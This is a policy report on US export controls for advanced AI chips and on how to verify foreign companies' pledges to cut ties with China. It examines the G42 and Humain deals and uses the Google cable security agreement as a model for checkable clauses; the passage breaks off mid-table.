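# Verifying corporate pledges to cut ties with adversary states in exchange for advanced AI chips

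## What is promised, what is given in return, and under which law

Several companies outside the United States have promised to cut their ties with China and have received advanced American AI chips in return. The best-known case is G42, an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi. Depending on the deal, a company may agree to sell its shares in Chinese firms, remove Chinese equipment from its network, vet its staff, or deny certain customers access to its machines. Each step cuts an adversary tie, meaning a link of ownership, money, equipment, staff or customers between a company and a country that the US government lists as an adversary under American law. Most of the ties at issue are with China.

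The companies want to buy, or rent access to, large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, which developers need to train and run leading AI models.

### Why Washington can ask for promises

American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, although factories in Taiwan make them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government regulate exports of goods within its jurisdiction, and their later transfer between foreign countries or between owners inside one country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses and polices exports, bases its chip rules, including the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), on that act. BIS also claims authority over chips from foreign factories that use American technology. A buyer in the Gulf therefore needs American consent both to receive the chips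 and to pass them on.

BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest control category starts at 4,800, with a lower threshold for very dense chips. Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre and limit the total, as BIS did for remote access in November 2026.

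Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on where the chips are going. Until July 2026, BIS required one for the United Arab Emirates because the country was in Country Group D:4, a set of destinations that raise missile-technology concerns. That month BIS removed the UAE from the group but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for government agencies and approved companies. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS said it did so because of the risk of diversion, in which controlled goods, or the use of them, pass to someone without authorisation. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt in those five countries, subject to reporting.

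A licence is also required for any buyer headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country (a list of states under US arms embargoes, China among them). The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in one of those places. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023 and confirms that it applies wherever the buyer's own offices are. BIS issued the guidance because exporters had asked whether the requirement was still in force. A year earlier, BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and some sellers had taken that as a broader relaxation of the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, another law firm's reading of the guidance,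 advises exporters to identify the customer's parent and its headquarters before shipping.

This ownership test leaves out many ties. A company with a Chinese minority shareholder, Huawei switches in its data centre and a portfolio of Chinese start-ups is not a D:5 company if it and its parent have their headquarters in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia. Bargaining starts when exports to the company's country need a licence, because US officials can refuse one until the company deals with the ties that worry them.

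The exchange was briefly open policy. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to give large chip clusters to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. It still applies the idea in the UAE, where it weighs an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" before approving a company to receive chips.

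### Four kinds of promise

The easiest promise to describe is a sale, in which the company agrees to dispose of its holdings in Chinese businesses, or to arrange the exit of a Chinese shareholder, by a certain date. The reasoning is that a firm with money in a Chinese AI developer has a motive to help that developer, and a large Chinese shareholder may be able to press the firm for favours.

Promises about equipment usually cover servers, switches, cameras and software from Chinese vendors in the company's network. They sometimes also cover the vendors' maintenance contracts, since an engineer who can log in to repair a machine may also be able to copy what is on it. A company can finish removing the old equipment, but a promise not to buy more has no natural end.

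A company may also promise to vet the people who can access the chips, including contractors and directors. US agencies have long experience with such vetting in foreign takeovers of US companies, where they often also place people with security duties inside the firm. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) often requires a security officer to oversee daily compliance, and may also require a security director on the board. In some cases it requires the foreign investor to be entirely passive and has a proxy holder or voting trustee run the business instead. CFIUS expects these people to act in the national security interest of the United States as they reasonably see it, and to meet officials without other company representatives present.

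The remaining kind of promise limits who hosts the chips and who uses them. A January 2026 rule on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 shows how such a condition can be worded. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

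Promises about use mattered because for many years the law had few rules about it. According to Wiley Rein, a Washington law firm, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent out chips to a customer that nobody could lawfully ship them to. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap, but earlier deals had to rely on a licence condition or on the company's word.

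### Three ways to make a promise binding

A company faces few consequences for breaking a promise made in a press release. American agencies have three main legal instruments for making such a promise binding, which developed in different fields.

On the export route, BIS attaches conditions to export licences, and a licence's conditions bind for as long as anyone uses it. The licence holder is normally the exporter, such as a chip designer or server maker, which must pass the conditions on to the foreign customer in writing. The company that promised to cut its Chinese ties is therefore often not the licence holder.

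The UAE now has an arrangement that doesn't require a licence for each sale. Under *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company applies to join a list of approved recipients, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are on the list, but their places lapse on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. This approval removes the individual licence, to which BIS would ordinarily attach conditions, so much of the remaining leverage lies in the expiry date and the power to remove a company from the list.

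CFIUS, the second route, reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risk. It can let a deal proceed subject to a national security agreement, a binding contract between the companies and US agencies. It may do so only if other laws do not give adequate authority to address the risk and it has determined that the agreement's terms will resolve that risk. The terms must also be reasonably calculated to be effective, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. The Treasury coordinates the monitoring and, for each agreement, names at least one other agency to share the work. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the number of these agreements grew roughly fourfold in the decade to 2022, and that the Defense Department and the Treasury managed the most.

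The third route is telecoms licensing. A company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries or to land an undersea cable in the United States. If an applicant has substantial foreign ownership, the FCC generally asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group of agencies that the Justice Department leads with Homeland Security and Defense. Team Telecom may ask the applicant for a letter of assurance, which is a fairly short written promise, or for a full national security agreement in harder cases. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the licence. CFIUS also accepts letters of assurance, so a letter of assurance can come from either route.

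| Route | Who signs | What the firm gains | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence (BIS) | The exporter applies; the foreign recipient accepts the conditions | Advanced chips | BIS, its officers abroad, and the exporter | The licence; fines of up to twice the value of the deal; a ban on receiving US goods; prison in criminal cases |
| National security agreement (CFIUS) | The parties to the investment and US agencies | Clearance to buy or keep a stake in a US business | The Treasury and at least one other agency, often with a third-party monitor | Fines (the largest made public is $60 million); a new review of the deal; a court injunction |
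| Letter of assurance or agreement (Team Telecom, FCC) | The telecoms company, to the agencies | A licence for telecoms services or a cable | Team Telecom, which reports to the FCC | The licence; fines |

For a foreign company that only wants to buy chips, usually only the export route is open. CFIUS has no authority over a Gulf firm that buys servers unless the firm also invests in an American business, and the FCC has none unless the firm wants a US telecoms licence. The other two routes are still the best guide to how such promises work, because agencies have spent many years writing and policing very similar clauses there. The comparison is limited because a company under a CFIUS agreement has a business in the United States that inspectors can visit and courts can reach, while a data centre in Abu Dhabi is on another government's territory.

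*Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements* presents trust as the foundation of any agreement. Under this older practice, officials first decide whether they trust the parties, and only then consider whether the terms would work, whether anyone could verify them, and what motives and incentives the parties have. Officials usually ask a chip buyer to cut its Chinese ties because those ties have made them doubt the buyer. If they applied the Justice Department's order of questions strictly to chip deals, they might reject some of these companies before anyone drafted an agreement.

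### Which countries count

As of August 2026, the Commerce Department lists six foreign adversaries in *Determination of foreign adversaries*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR): China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". The Commerce Secretary may list a foreign government or person for "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" that seriously harm US national security or the safety of Americans. The designation officially applies only to an executive order on technology supply chains and the rules under it. The Secretary can change the list without prior notice, with immediate effect.

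Other departments keep their own lists. The Justice Department's list, for its rules on sensitive personal data, is in eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*. It names Venezuela, while the Commerce Department's list names Maduro.

The chip rules use Country Group D:5 for their ownership test, rather than either of those lists. D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes. If it differs from the State Department's list, that list prevails under the note to the table in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The State Department removed Cambodia from its embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed it from D:5 effective 3 February 2026. This took Cambodian companies out of the ownership test without requiring a decision about AI chips.

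China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia are on both the adversary list and D:5, but D:5 is longer. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* lists Afghanistan, Iraq and Nicaragua as embargoed countries, and none of them is on the adversary list. Macau counts as part of China on the adversary list but is not in D:5, which is why BIS always writes "Country Group D:5 or Macau" in its chip rules. A promise to avoid "foreign adversaries" would therefore still allow a company to rent chips to a Nicaraguan firm that BIS restricts, and a promise to avoid "D:5 companies" would not cover a parent company in Macau.

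### Kept on the day, still kept, and enough

People who ask whether a company has honoured its pledge may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for the others.

One-time compliance means the company did what it promised by the promised date. Contracts, payment records and share registers can usually show whether a sale closed before the deadline. Some companies still fail to sell on time, and CFIUS has fined two of them for it.

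Continuing compliance means that the promise still holds months or years later. A company can buy back shares, order new Chinese routers, or take on a customer whose owner turns out to be in Shenzhen. Documents from the day of the sale cannot reveal these changes, so someone with access to the site and the records has to keep checking, and that depends on budgets and politics. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that CFIUS made 40 on-site inspections in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, but 2024 was unusually busy and the five-year average was 47. Many more agreements are in force than a decade earlier, so 40 visits still provide only limited coverage.

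Compliance is sufficient if keeping the promise removes the risk that prompted it. CFIUS may use an agreement only if it has first determined that the measures will resolve the risk. That determination is a forecast, and if it is wrong, a company can keep every clause while the risk remains. Cloud rental is the clearest example from the chip rules. Before November 2026, a data centre in a third country could obey every restriction on shipping chips, resell none of them, and still rent their computing power to a Chinese developer, unless its own licence or pledge ruled that out.

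Whether a pledge is enough also depends on which risk an official has in mind. Selling a stake in a Chinese social-media company may reduce Beijing's influence over the seller, but it does nothing to stop a warehouse manager from diverting servers. Customer screening helps prevent forbidden rentals but does little about a compromised network switch. A third-party monitor, an independent firm that checks compliance and reports to the government, can establish whether a company sold the stake and still screens its customers. The officials who struck the bargain remain responsible for judging whether those were the right things to ask for.

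## The G42 bargain and other deals, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 the Biden administration regarded G42 as a national security risk because of its ties to Chinese companies and government agencies (Confino, 2023, *'We cannot work with both sides'*). The company was five years old and close to the Emirati state. According to Fortune (2023), its chair and controlling shareholder was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had built infrastructure with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer blacklisted by Washington, and held shares in Chinese technology firms. It was also working with Microsoft, OpenAI and the Californian chip designer Cerebras, and American officials feared that it would pass their technology to its Chinese partners.

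### The unpublished understanding of 2023

Most public information about the first bargain comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. In Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), they said G42 and BIS reached an understanding in 2023 that the company would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. One possible measure was placement on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign firms that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Senate Banking Democrats wrote in *American National Security for Sale* that G42 had been under evaluation for the list.

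Neither BIS nor G42 has published the understanding, so outsiders cannot check what G42 was required to sell, by what date, or whether the promise covered its customers as well as its investments.

A senior G42 representative told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the company had "willingly" sold its passive stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance (TikTok's owner), xFusion and Honor in November 2023. That account fits badly with the threat that Bloomberg's sources described. In December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. In February 2024, G42's investment fund told the same newspaper that it had sold everything it held in China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* also cites a later Bloomberg report that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another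 Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern how the two companies handled security, trade compliance and the responsible use of AI.

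Despite its name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft. The companies drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and it gives assurances to both. In its announcement, Microsoft called the agreement binding but did not say who could enforce it or what the penalty for a breach would be, and did not mention China. According to *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, an article on the technology news site TNW, the deal gives Microsoft the right to audit G42's use of its technology. The agreement has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how far that right goes.

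The arrangement made Microsoft a kind of guarantor. Microsoft had people inside G42, could see the systems running on Azure, and had a reputation in Washington to protect. But it also had $1.5 billion at stake and wanted G42 to grow. No published document gives Smith the duties to the US government that a CFIUS security director has.

Congress was uneasy about the lack of detail. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) records a January 2024 finding that G42 had extensive ties to several Chinese firms involved in state surveillance and military research. The committee accepted that the partnership could benefit American business and bring the UAE closer, but warned that it could open a back door to China. It asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies,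 for an official view of the risks, and argued that the government should let the deal proceed only after that scrutiny.

Within months, in late 2024, the US government reportedly licensed exports of Nvidia H100s to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre around that time. Company representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence to dispute this, but doubted that commercial standards would hold up against state-backed attackers. Theirs is one of the few first-hand accounts by outsiders, though it relied heavily on private interviews with officials and executives, some of whom the UAE embassy had suggested.

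### 500,000 chips on paper, 35,000 on licence

G42 wanted far more computing power than the Microsoft arrangement provided, and the Trump administration seemed ready to allow it. In May 2025 the US and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' summary, the preliminary terms would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The plans included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was to use Nvidia's GB300 systems.

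Licences came slowly. In October 2025 the administration approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but reportedly not for G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that a G42 spokesperson responded by describing the company's safeguards, which included screening customers and staff and banning Chinese nationals from working in its data centres. The spokesperson said G42 had built these safeguards to "meet and exceed license conditions". The conditions were not public.

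On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's 35,000 were about a third of the 100,000 a year that the May plan set aside for it. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), a Reuters story, valued 35,000 chips at roughly $1 billion.

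The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It said BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may have been unsettled when officials announced the approvals. In a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and that it had approval under BIS guidelines. In January the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo broadly in favour of the exports, recommended making the requirements public.

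In February 2026, G42 also announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system that would give continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it at a congressional hearing as a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). He also said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access. G42 had announced only a plan, with no completion date and no penalty for abandoning it, although TNW counts the monitoring as a concession the company has made.

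### The July 2026 rule

The rule that lets G42 and Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence took effect on 10 July 2026, and BIS published it on 14 July. It puts them on the list of approved recipients until 6 April 2027. BIS gave the same permission, with no end date, to eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI).

G42's entry in the Federal Register is one row of a table, giving the company's name and the goods it may receive. BIS set no limit on the number of chips and left the address column blank, so the permission is not tied to a particular data centre. No clause requires G42 to stay out of Chinese investments, keep Huawei equipment off its network, vet its staff or turn away Chinese customers. BIS notes that the older controls on dangerous uses and users still apply, so an exporter still needs a licence in some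 cases, such as a sale involving a blacklisted buyer.

Any comparison with G42's earlier terms must rely on descriptions of them, because the licences are also unpublished. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on an American law and policy site, concludes that the licences had limited remote access from China and that those limits no longer apply. It dates from August, before the November rule on remote access narrowed that gap. G42 also no longer needs the export approvals that carried the security and reporting requirements of November 2025. Only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had arrived by the time the rule came out.

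G42 may well keep its safeguards, and it said in response to the rule that it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards". But it now keeps them by choice or under its contract with Microsoft, and the main pressure from the US government is the April deadline.

The official reasons for the change had little to do with Chinese ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres. G42's divestment may have made the decision easier, but Washington justified the package, which gave G42 its largest benefit so far, mainly by the military alliance.

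BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also heads, although no pledge from MGX has been published. MGX had used a cryptocurrency from a Trump family venture to make a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reposted CNBC report.

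### Becoming a "U.S. company"

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list. It did not define the phrase, which appears only in the rule's explanatory introduction. The binding text contains only the expiry date. Read literally, it would end the permission on that date even if G42 had become a U.S. company, unless BIS acted first.

The phrase could mean several things, which would change G42 to very different degrees. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean that the companies must have their headquarters in the United States. G42 could do that with Sheikh Tahnoon still in control. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". The phrase could also mean a new American entity,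 which might hold the chips while the rest of G42 stayed as it is.

American ownership would give US authorities more legal reach over the company, but without further terms, it would not let them see who was renting the chips.

If G42 does not become American in time, it can request an advisory opinion from BIS. The rule includes "compliance capabilities and track record" in its test for a related permission covering military and dual-use goods. Chip applicants follow the same procedure, but the rule does not repeat the test for them. G42's track record is disputed. Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, the company had severed its Chinese ties. The Senate Banking Democrats cite reporting that US intelligence officials caught G42 providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. Their document is partisan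 and the underlying intelligence is not public, but BIS would have to assess the allegation if it took the test seriously.

G42 seems to have begun talks about its ownership. The day after the rule was published, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. On 4 September Bloomberg, as summarised by TNW, cited unnamed sources who said that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision. G42 declined to discuss confidential transactions. It already has American shareholders in Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, so a minority stake has evidently not been enough.

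In mid-November, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still described G42 as backed by Abu Dhabi. By then the politics had become harder, and members of Congress were pushing for chip-control bills in the annual defence act. In early December 2026, G42 had four months left.

Washington's earlier decisions, like the ownership condition, favoured American companies. The first large licence went to a Microsoft-run site, and the October 2025 approvals went only to American firms. The July rule sets no expiry date for the American companies it covers. TNW argues that export control now depends on who owns the company holding the chips. If so, cutting ties with China has been necessary for G42 but has never earned it lasting access.

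### Humain's promise about Huawei

Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, made a much smaller public promise. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees to obtain chips. The one he named was that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later the Commerce Department approved Humain's 35,000 chips in the same statement as G42's, under the same undisclosed requirements.

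Amin's promise, as stated, covers only future purchases from one supplier, not other Chinese vendors, existing equipment, Chinese investors or Chinese customers. The unpublished guarantees may cover some of those. Saudi Arabia as a whole has kept warmer ties to Chinese firms than the UAE, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, so the gaps matter more there.

Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. On the day of the approval, it had also announced plans to buy 600,000, and in October 2026 it set out a plan with Nvidia to install about 27,000 in several phases. The July rule did not ease controls on Saudi Arabia, where advanced chips still need a licence. Humain remains subject to licence conditions that G42 no longer faces, although G42 has publicly given up far more than Humain.

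| Date | Promise | What the public can read | What the firm received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G42 to pare back its presence in China | No text; unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law | It avoided possible punitive measures |
| November 2023 to February 2024 | G42 to sell Chinese holdings and drop Chinese hardware | Company statements to journalists and researchers | Microsoft's investment, two months later |
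| April 2024 | Assurance agreement between G42 and Microsoft | Microsoft's short description; no text | $1.5 billion and, later in 2024, chips at a Microsoft-run site |
| October 2025 | Humain not to buy from Huawei | Its chief executive's spoken words; the other guarantees are unknown | Up to 35,000 chips |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain to meet security and reporting requirements | That they exist; the contents are unknown | The same 35,000 chips each |
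| February 2026 | G42 to build a chip-monitoring system | G42's announcement of its intent | Praise from the State Department |
| July 2026 | G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" | The phrase, in an official rule, undefined | Licence-free chips until 6 April 2027 |

Only one item in the table, the one about becoming American, has an official public text. That text comes from BIS and concerns G42's identity, not its conduct toward China.

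### The argument over such deals

The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept conditions to get American technology. CSIS judged that the United States had a strong bargaining position because it could offer chips, AI models and cloud services together, a package China could not match at scale. G42 is the best evidence for this view. It gave up Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment that it had already paid for. One senior Emirati official told CSIS researchers that in sensitive technology "decoupling is the right word". If Washington had simply refused G42, the company might have stayed with Huawei, and American officials would then have had no say in how it ran its data centres.

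Supporters also point to the need for more computing capacity. The Middle East Institute describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by adding capacity abroad as well as at home, and the Gulf has cheap energy and builds quickly. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the Gulf partnerships as possible models for other countries, provided that the parties build in transparency, accountability and security. CSET also warns that China's chips and cloud services are improving, so the time for making such deals may be short.

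One objection to the deal is that G42's break with China may not go very deep. CSIS found it odd that Beijing had not publicly objected when G42 stripped out Chinese hardware, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, and suggested that the two governments might have a quiet agreement. That is speculation, and Beijing may simply have valued its wider relationship with Abu Dhabi. A more solid objection is that the pledge covers only G42. It does not bind the state telecoms operator e&, which signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks, including data centres. e& owns 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owns the other 60%.

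Critics add that cutting ties does not prevent theft or remote use. Hosting a leading AI model abroad exposes to theft its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A company with no Chinese shareholders can still be hacked or deceived by a customer.

Just Security criticizes the July rule, finding no new security commitments from the UAE in return and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It argues that control over computing power may prove one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and that the administration gave much of it away. Supporters could answer that most of G42's concessions came earlier, and that the April deadline and the ownership talks show Washington still has something to bargain with.

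Much of the disagreement is about what Gulf companies would do if Washington refused them chips or asked for more in return. CSIS judged that China cannot yet supply comparable chips at scale. If so, the American offer is attractive enough to change a company's behaviour, and American officials had little need to accept terms that outsiders cannot read. But CSET warned about China's progress, and a buyer with a good alternative may walk away from strict conditions. CSIS recommended a middle course of supporting Microsoft-led projects, being careful about endorsing the UAE's wider ambitions, and asking what the UAE government is doing to cut Chinese ties at technology companies other than G42. The July rule did not require the UAE to answer that question.

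## Writing a pledge that can be checked

An inspector cannot check a pledge that says only "We have cut ties with China". A company could say this after selling its shares in a Chinese start-up, even if Huawei engineers still maintained its network. It could also say this after transferring the shares to a sister company with the same owner. The drafters therefore have to specify which ties count, who must give them up, by what date, and which records will prove it.

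### What the law asks of a clause

The law on CFIUS, in subsection (l) of the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, requires measures to be effective, verifiable and open to monitoring and enforcement. These requirements bind only CFIUS, but they work as a checklist for any pledge.

A clause can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A data-centre company's promise to resist Chinese influence would be effective if kept, but no record could show that it had been. If the company instead promises to send Washington a monthly list of visitors, officials can compare the list with the gate log, but neither will show a vendor's engineer who logs in from Shenzhen. A better clause would bar remote log-ins by Chinese vendors, require the company to record every session, and let inspectors read the records whenever they ask.

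A clause also has to work in practice. For example, a rule that officials must approve every repair will fail the first time a power unit burns out at night, unless it allows for emergencies.

### A published agreement, part by part

CFIUS keeps its agreements confidential, but two that Team Telecom negotiated are public. They concern the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea cable linking Los Angeles with Taiwan and the Philippines. Google and Facebook (now Meta) applied for a licence in 2017 with Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), a Hong Kong company. The original plan also included a link to Hong Kong, which would have been the first direct cable between that city and the United States. That link worried American officials because PLDC belonged to Dr. Peng, a Chinese telecoms group, according to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network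 System's Hong Kong*.

The applicants withdrew their application in August 2020, and Google and Meta applied again without the Hong Kong landing. In December 2021 each signed a national security agreement with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments. A month later the FCC (2022) made both agreements conditions of the cable licence.

PLDC stayed in the project and still owned four of the six fibre pairs in the main trunk, which gave it about two-thirds of the votes over the shared equipment, although its pairs were not to carry traffic. The agreements therefore had to restrict a remaining Chinese tie. Google's version, the Justice Department's *National Security Agreement*, runs to nearly 30 pages.

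The definitions determine what counts as a breach. "Access" means the ability to read, divert, alter or switch off anything on the network, physically or remotely, so an inspector who finds a working PLDC password has found a breach, even if nobody ever used it. "Principal Equipment" covers fifteen listed kinds of hardware and software and anything else that does the same job, including items the company has "definitive plans" to install.

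Most of the duties fall on GU Holdings, the Google subsidiary that holds the licence. Google also signed, but only the clauses that mention Google apply to it. The duties also pass to successors and to affiliates with control or influence over the cable, so GU Holdings cannot avoid the duties by moving the cable to another Google company.

GU Holdings must appoint a security officer, an information security officer and a compliance officer, and the three departments can reject its choices. The security officer must be a US citizen living in the United States and must normally meet officials in person within 72 hours of a request. If GU Holdings plans to dismiss any of these officers, it must normally send the departments its reasons at least five days beforehand. Without that rule, the company could dismiss an officer who had reported a problem, and the departments would find out only afterwards.

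Several clauses name PLDC. GU Holdings must keep it from operating the Taiwan segment or seeing proprietary information about the cable, and may not sign anything that increases PLDC's share. Influence is harder to forbid because no inspector can measure it, so GU Holdings must tell the departments within 48 hours if it has reason to believe that PLDC has tried to influence its business in a way meant to harm the cable's performance.

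The equipment clauses rely on prior approval. GU Holdings submits a list of every main item with its maker, model and version, then gives notice before it changes equipment or vendors. In an emergency it may make repairs first and explain them within ten days. A missed deadline counts as the departments' consent only if they had asked for more information, received it, and then let the extended period run out. A government shutdown pauses these deadlines.

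| Duty in Google's agreement | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Nominate the three officers | 30 days after signing |
| List the main equipment and vendors | 60 days after signing; the departments then have 60 days to decide |
| Submit policies on physical security, network security and staff screening | 60 days after signing; the departments then have 90 days |
| Give notice of maintenance that changes equipment | 15 days before |
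| Give notice of a change of vendor | 30 days before |
| Identify an outside firm that will help run the network | 60 days before it starts |
| Report an incident or a material breach | 48 hours, with a fuller report within 15 days |
| Report a new foreign owner above 5% | 10 days |
| Admit inspectors | 48 hours' notice, or none in urgent cases |
| Cut traffic to and from the United States on request | 24 hours |

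The departments may also order an outside audit, normally no more than once a year. GU Holdings nominates the firms and pays for the audit, but the departments approve the auditor, its method and its scope, and they see its fee. The auditor sends its reports to both the company and the departments, and meets officials without the company if the officials ask.

Some clauses would be hard to enforce. Google must "continue to pursue diversification" of its connection points in Asia, a promise it could arguably keep without opening any new ones. Its only firm duty under that clause is to offer officials a briefing twice a year on its "measurable steps". GU Holdings must take "practicable measures" against unauthorised log-ins. The drafters tied that phrase to published cybersecurity standards, without which it would mean very little.

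If GU Holdings breaks the agreement, the departments can ask the FCC to revoke the licence, fine the company or disable the Taiwan segment. They can also go to court, where an order should be easier to obtain because the company accepted in advance that a breach would cause the United States "irreparable injury". The company also gave up any claim to immunity as an arm of a foreign state. That waiver is a formality for Google, but it would matter for a company like Humain, which is backed by a sovereign wealth fund.

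The agreement has no end date. If PLDC gives up its share in the cable, the parties must try to agree on changes. If the departments decide that the terms no longer address the risk, GU Holdings must satisfy their concerns. This shifts the risk of a bad forecast onto the company, a large concession that a foreign chip buyer might refuse.

### One sentence, redrafted

A Gulf cloud company that wants American chips might write to Washington, "We have sold our investments in China." The clauses below show what the company would need to write instead to make its pledge checkable. The company and the sale date are invented, and several of the time limits come from Google's agreement. "The agency" is whichever US body accepts the pledge.

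| Question | Clause | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Which holdings? | "Chinese Holding" means any share, option, convertible loan or fund interest in a company that has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or that such a company controls. | The company sells its shares but keeps a loan that converts back into shares, or a stake in a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary. |
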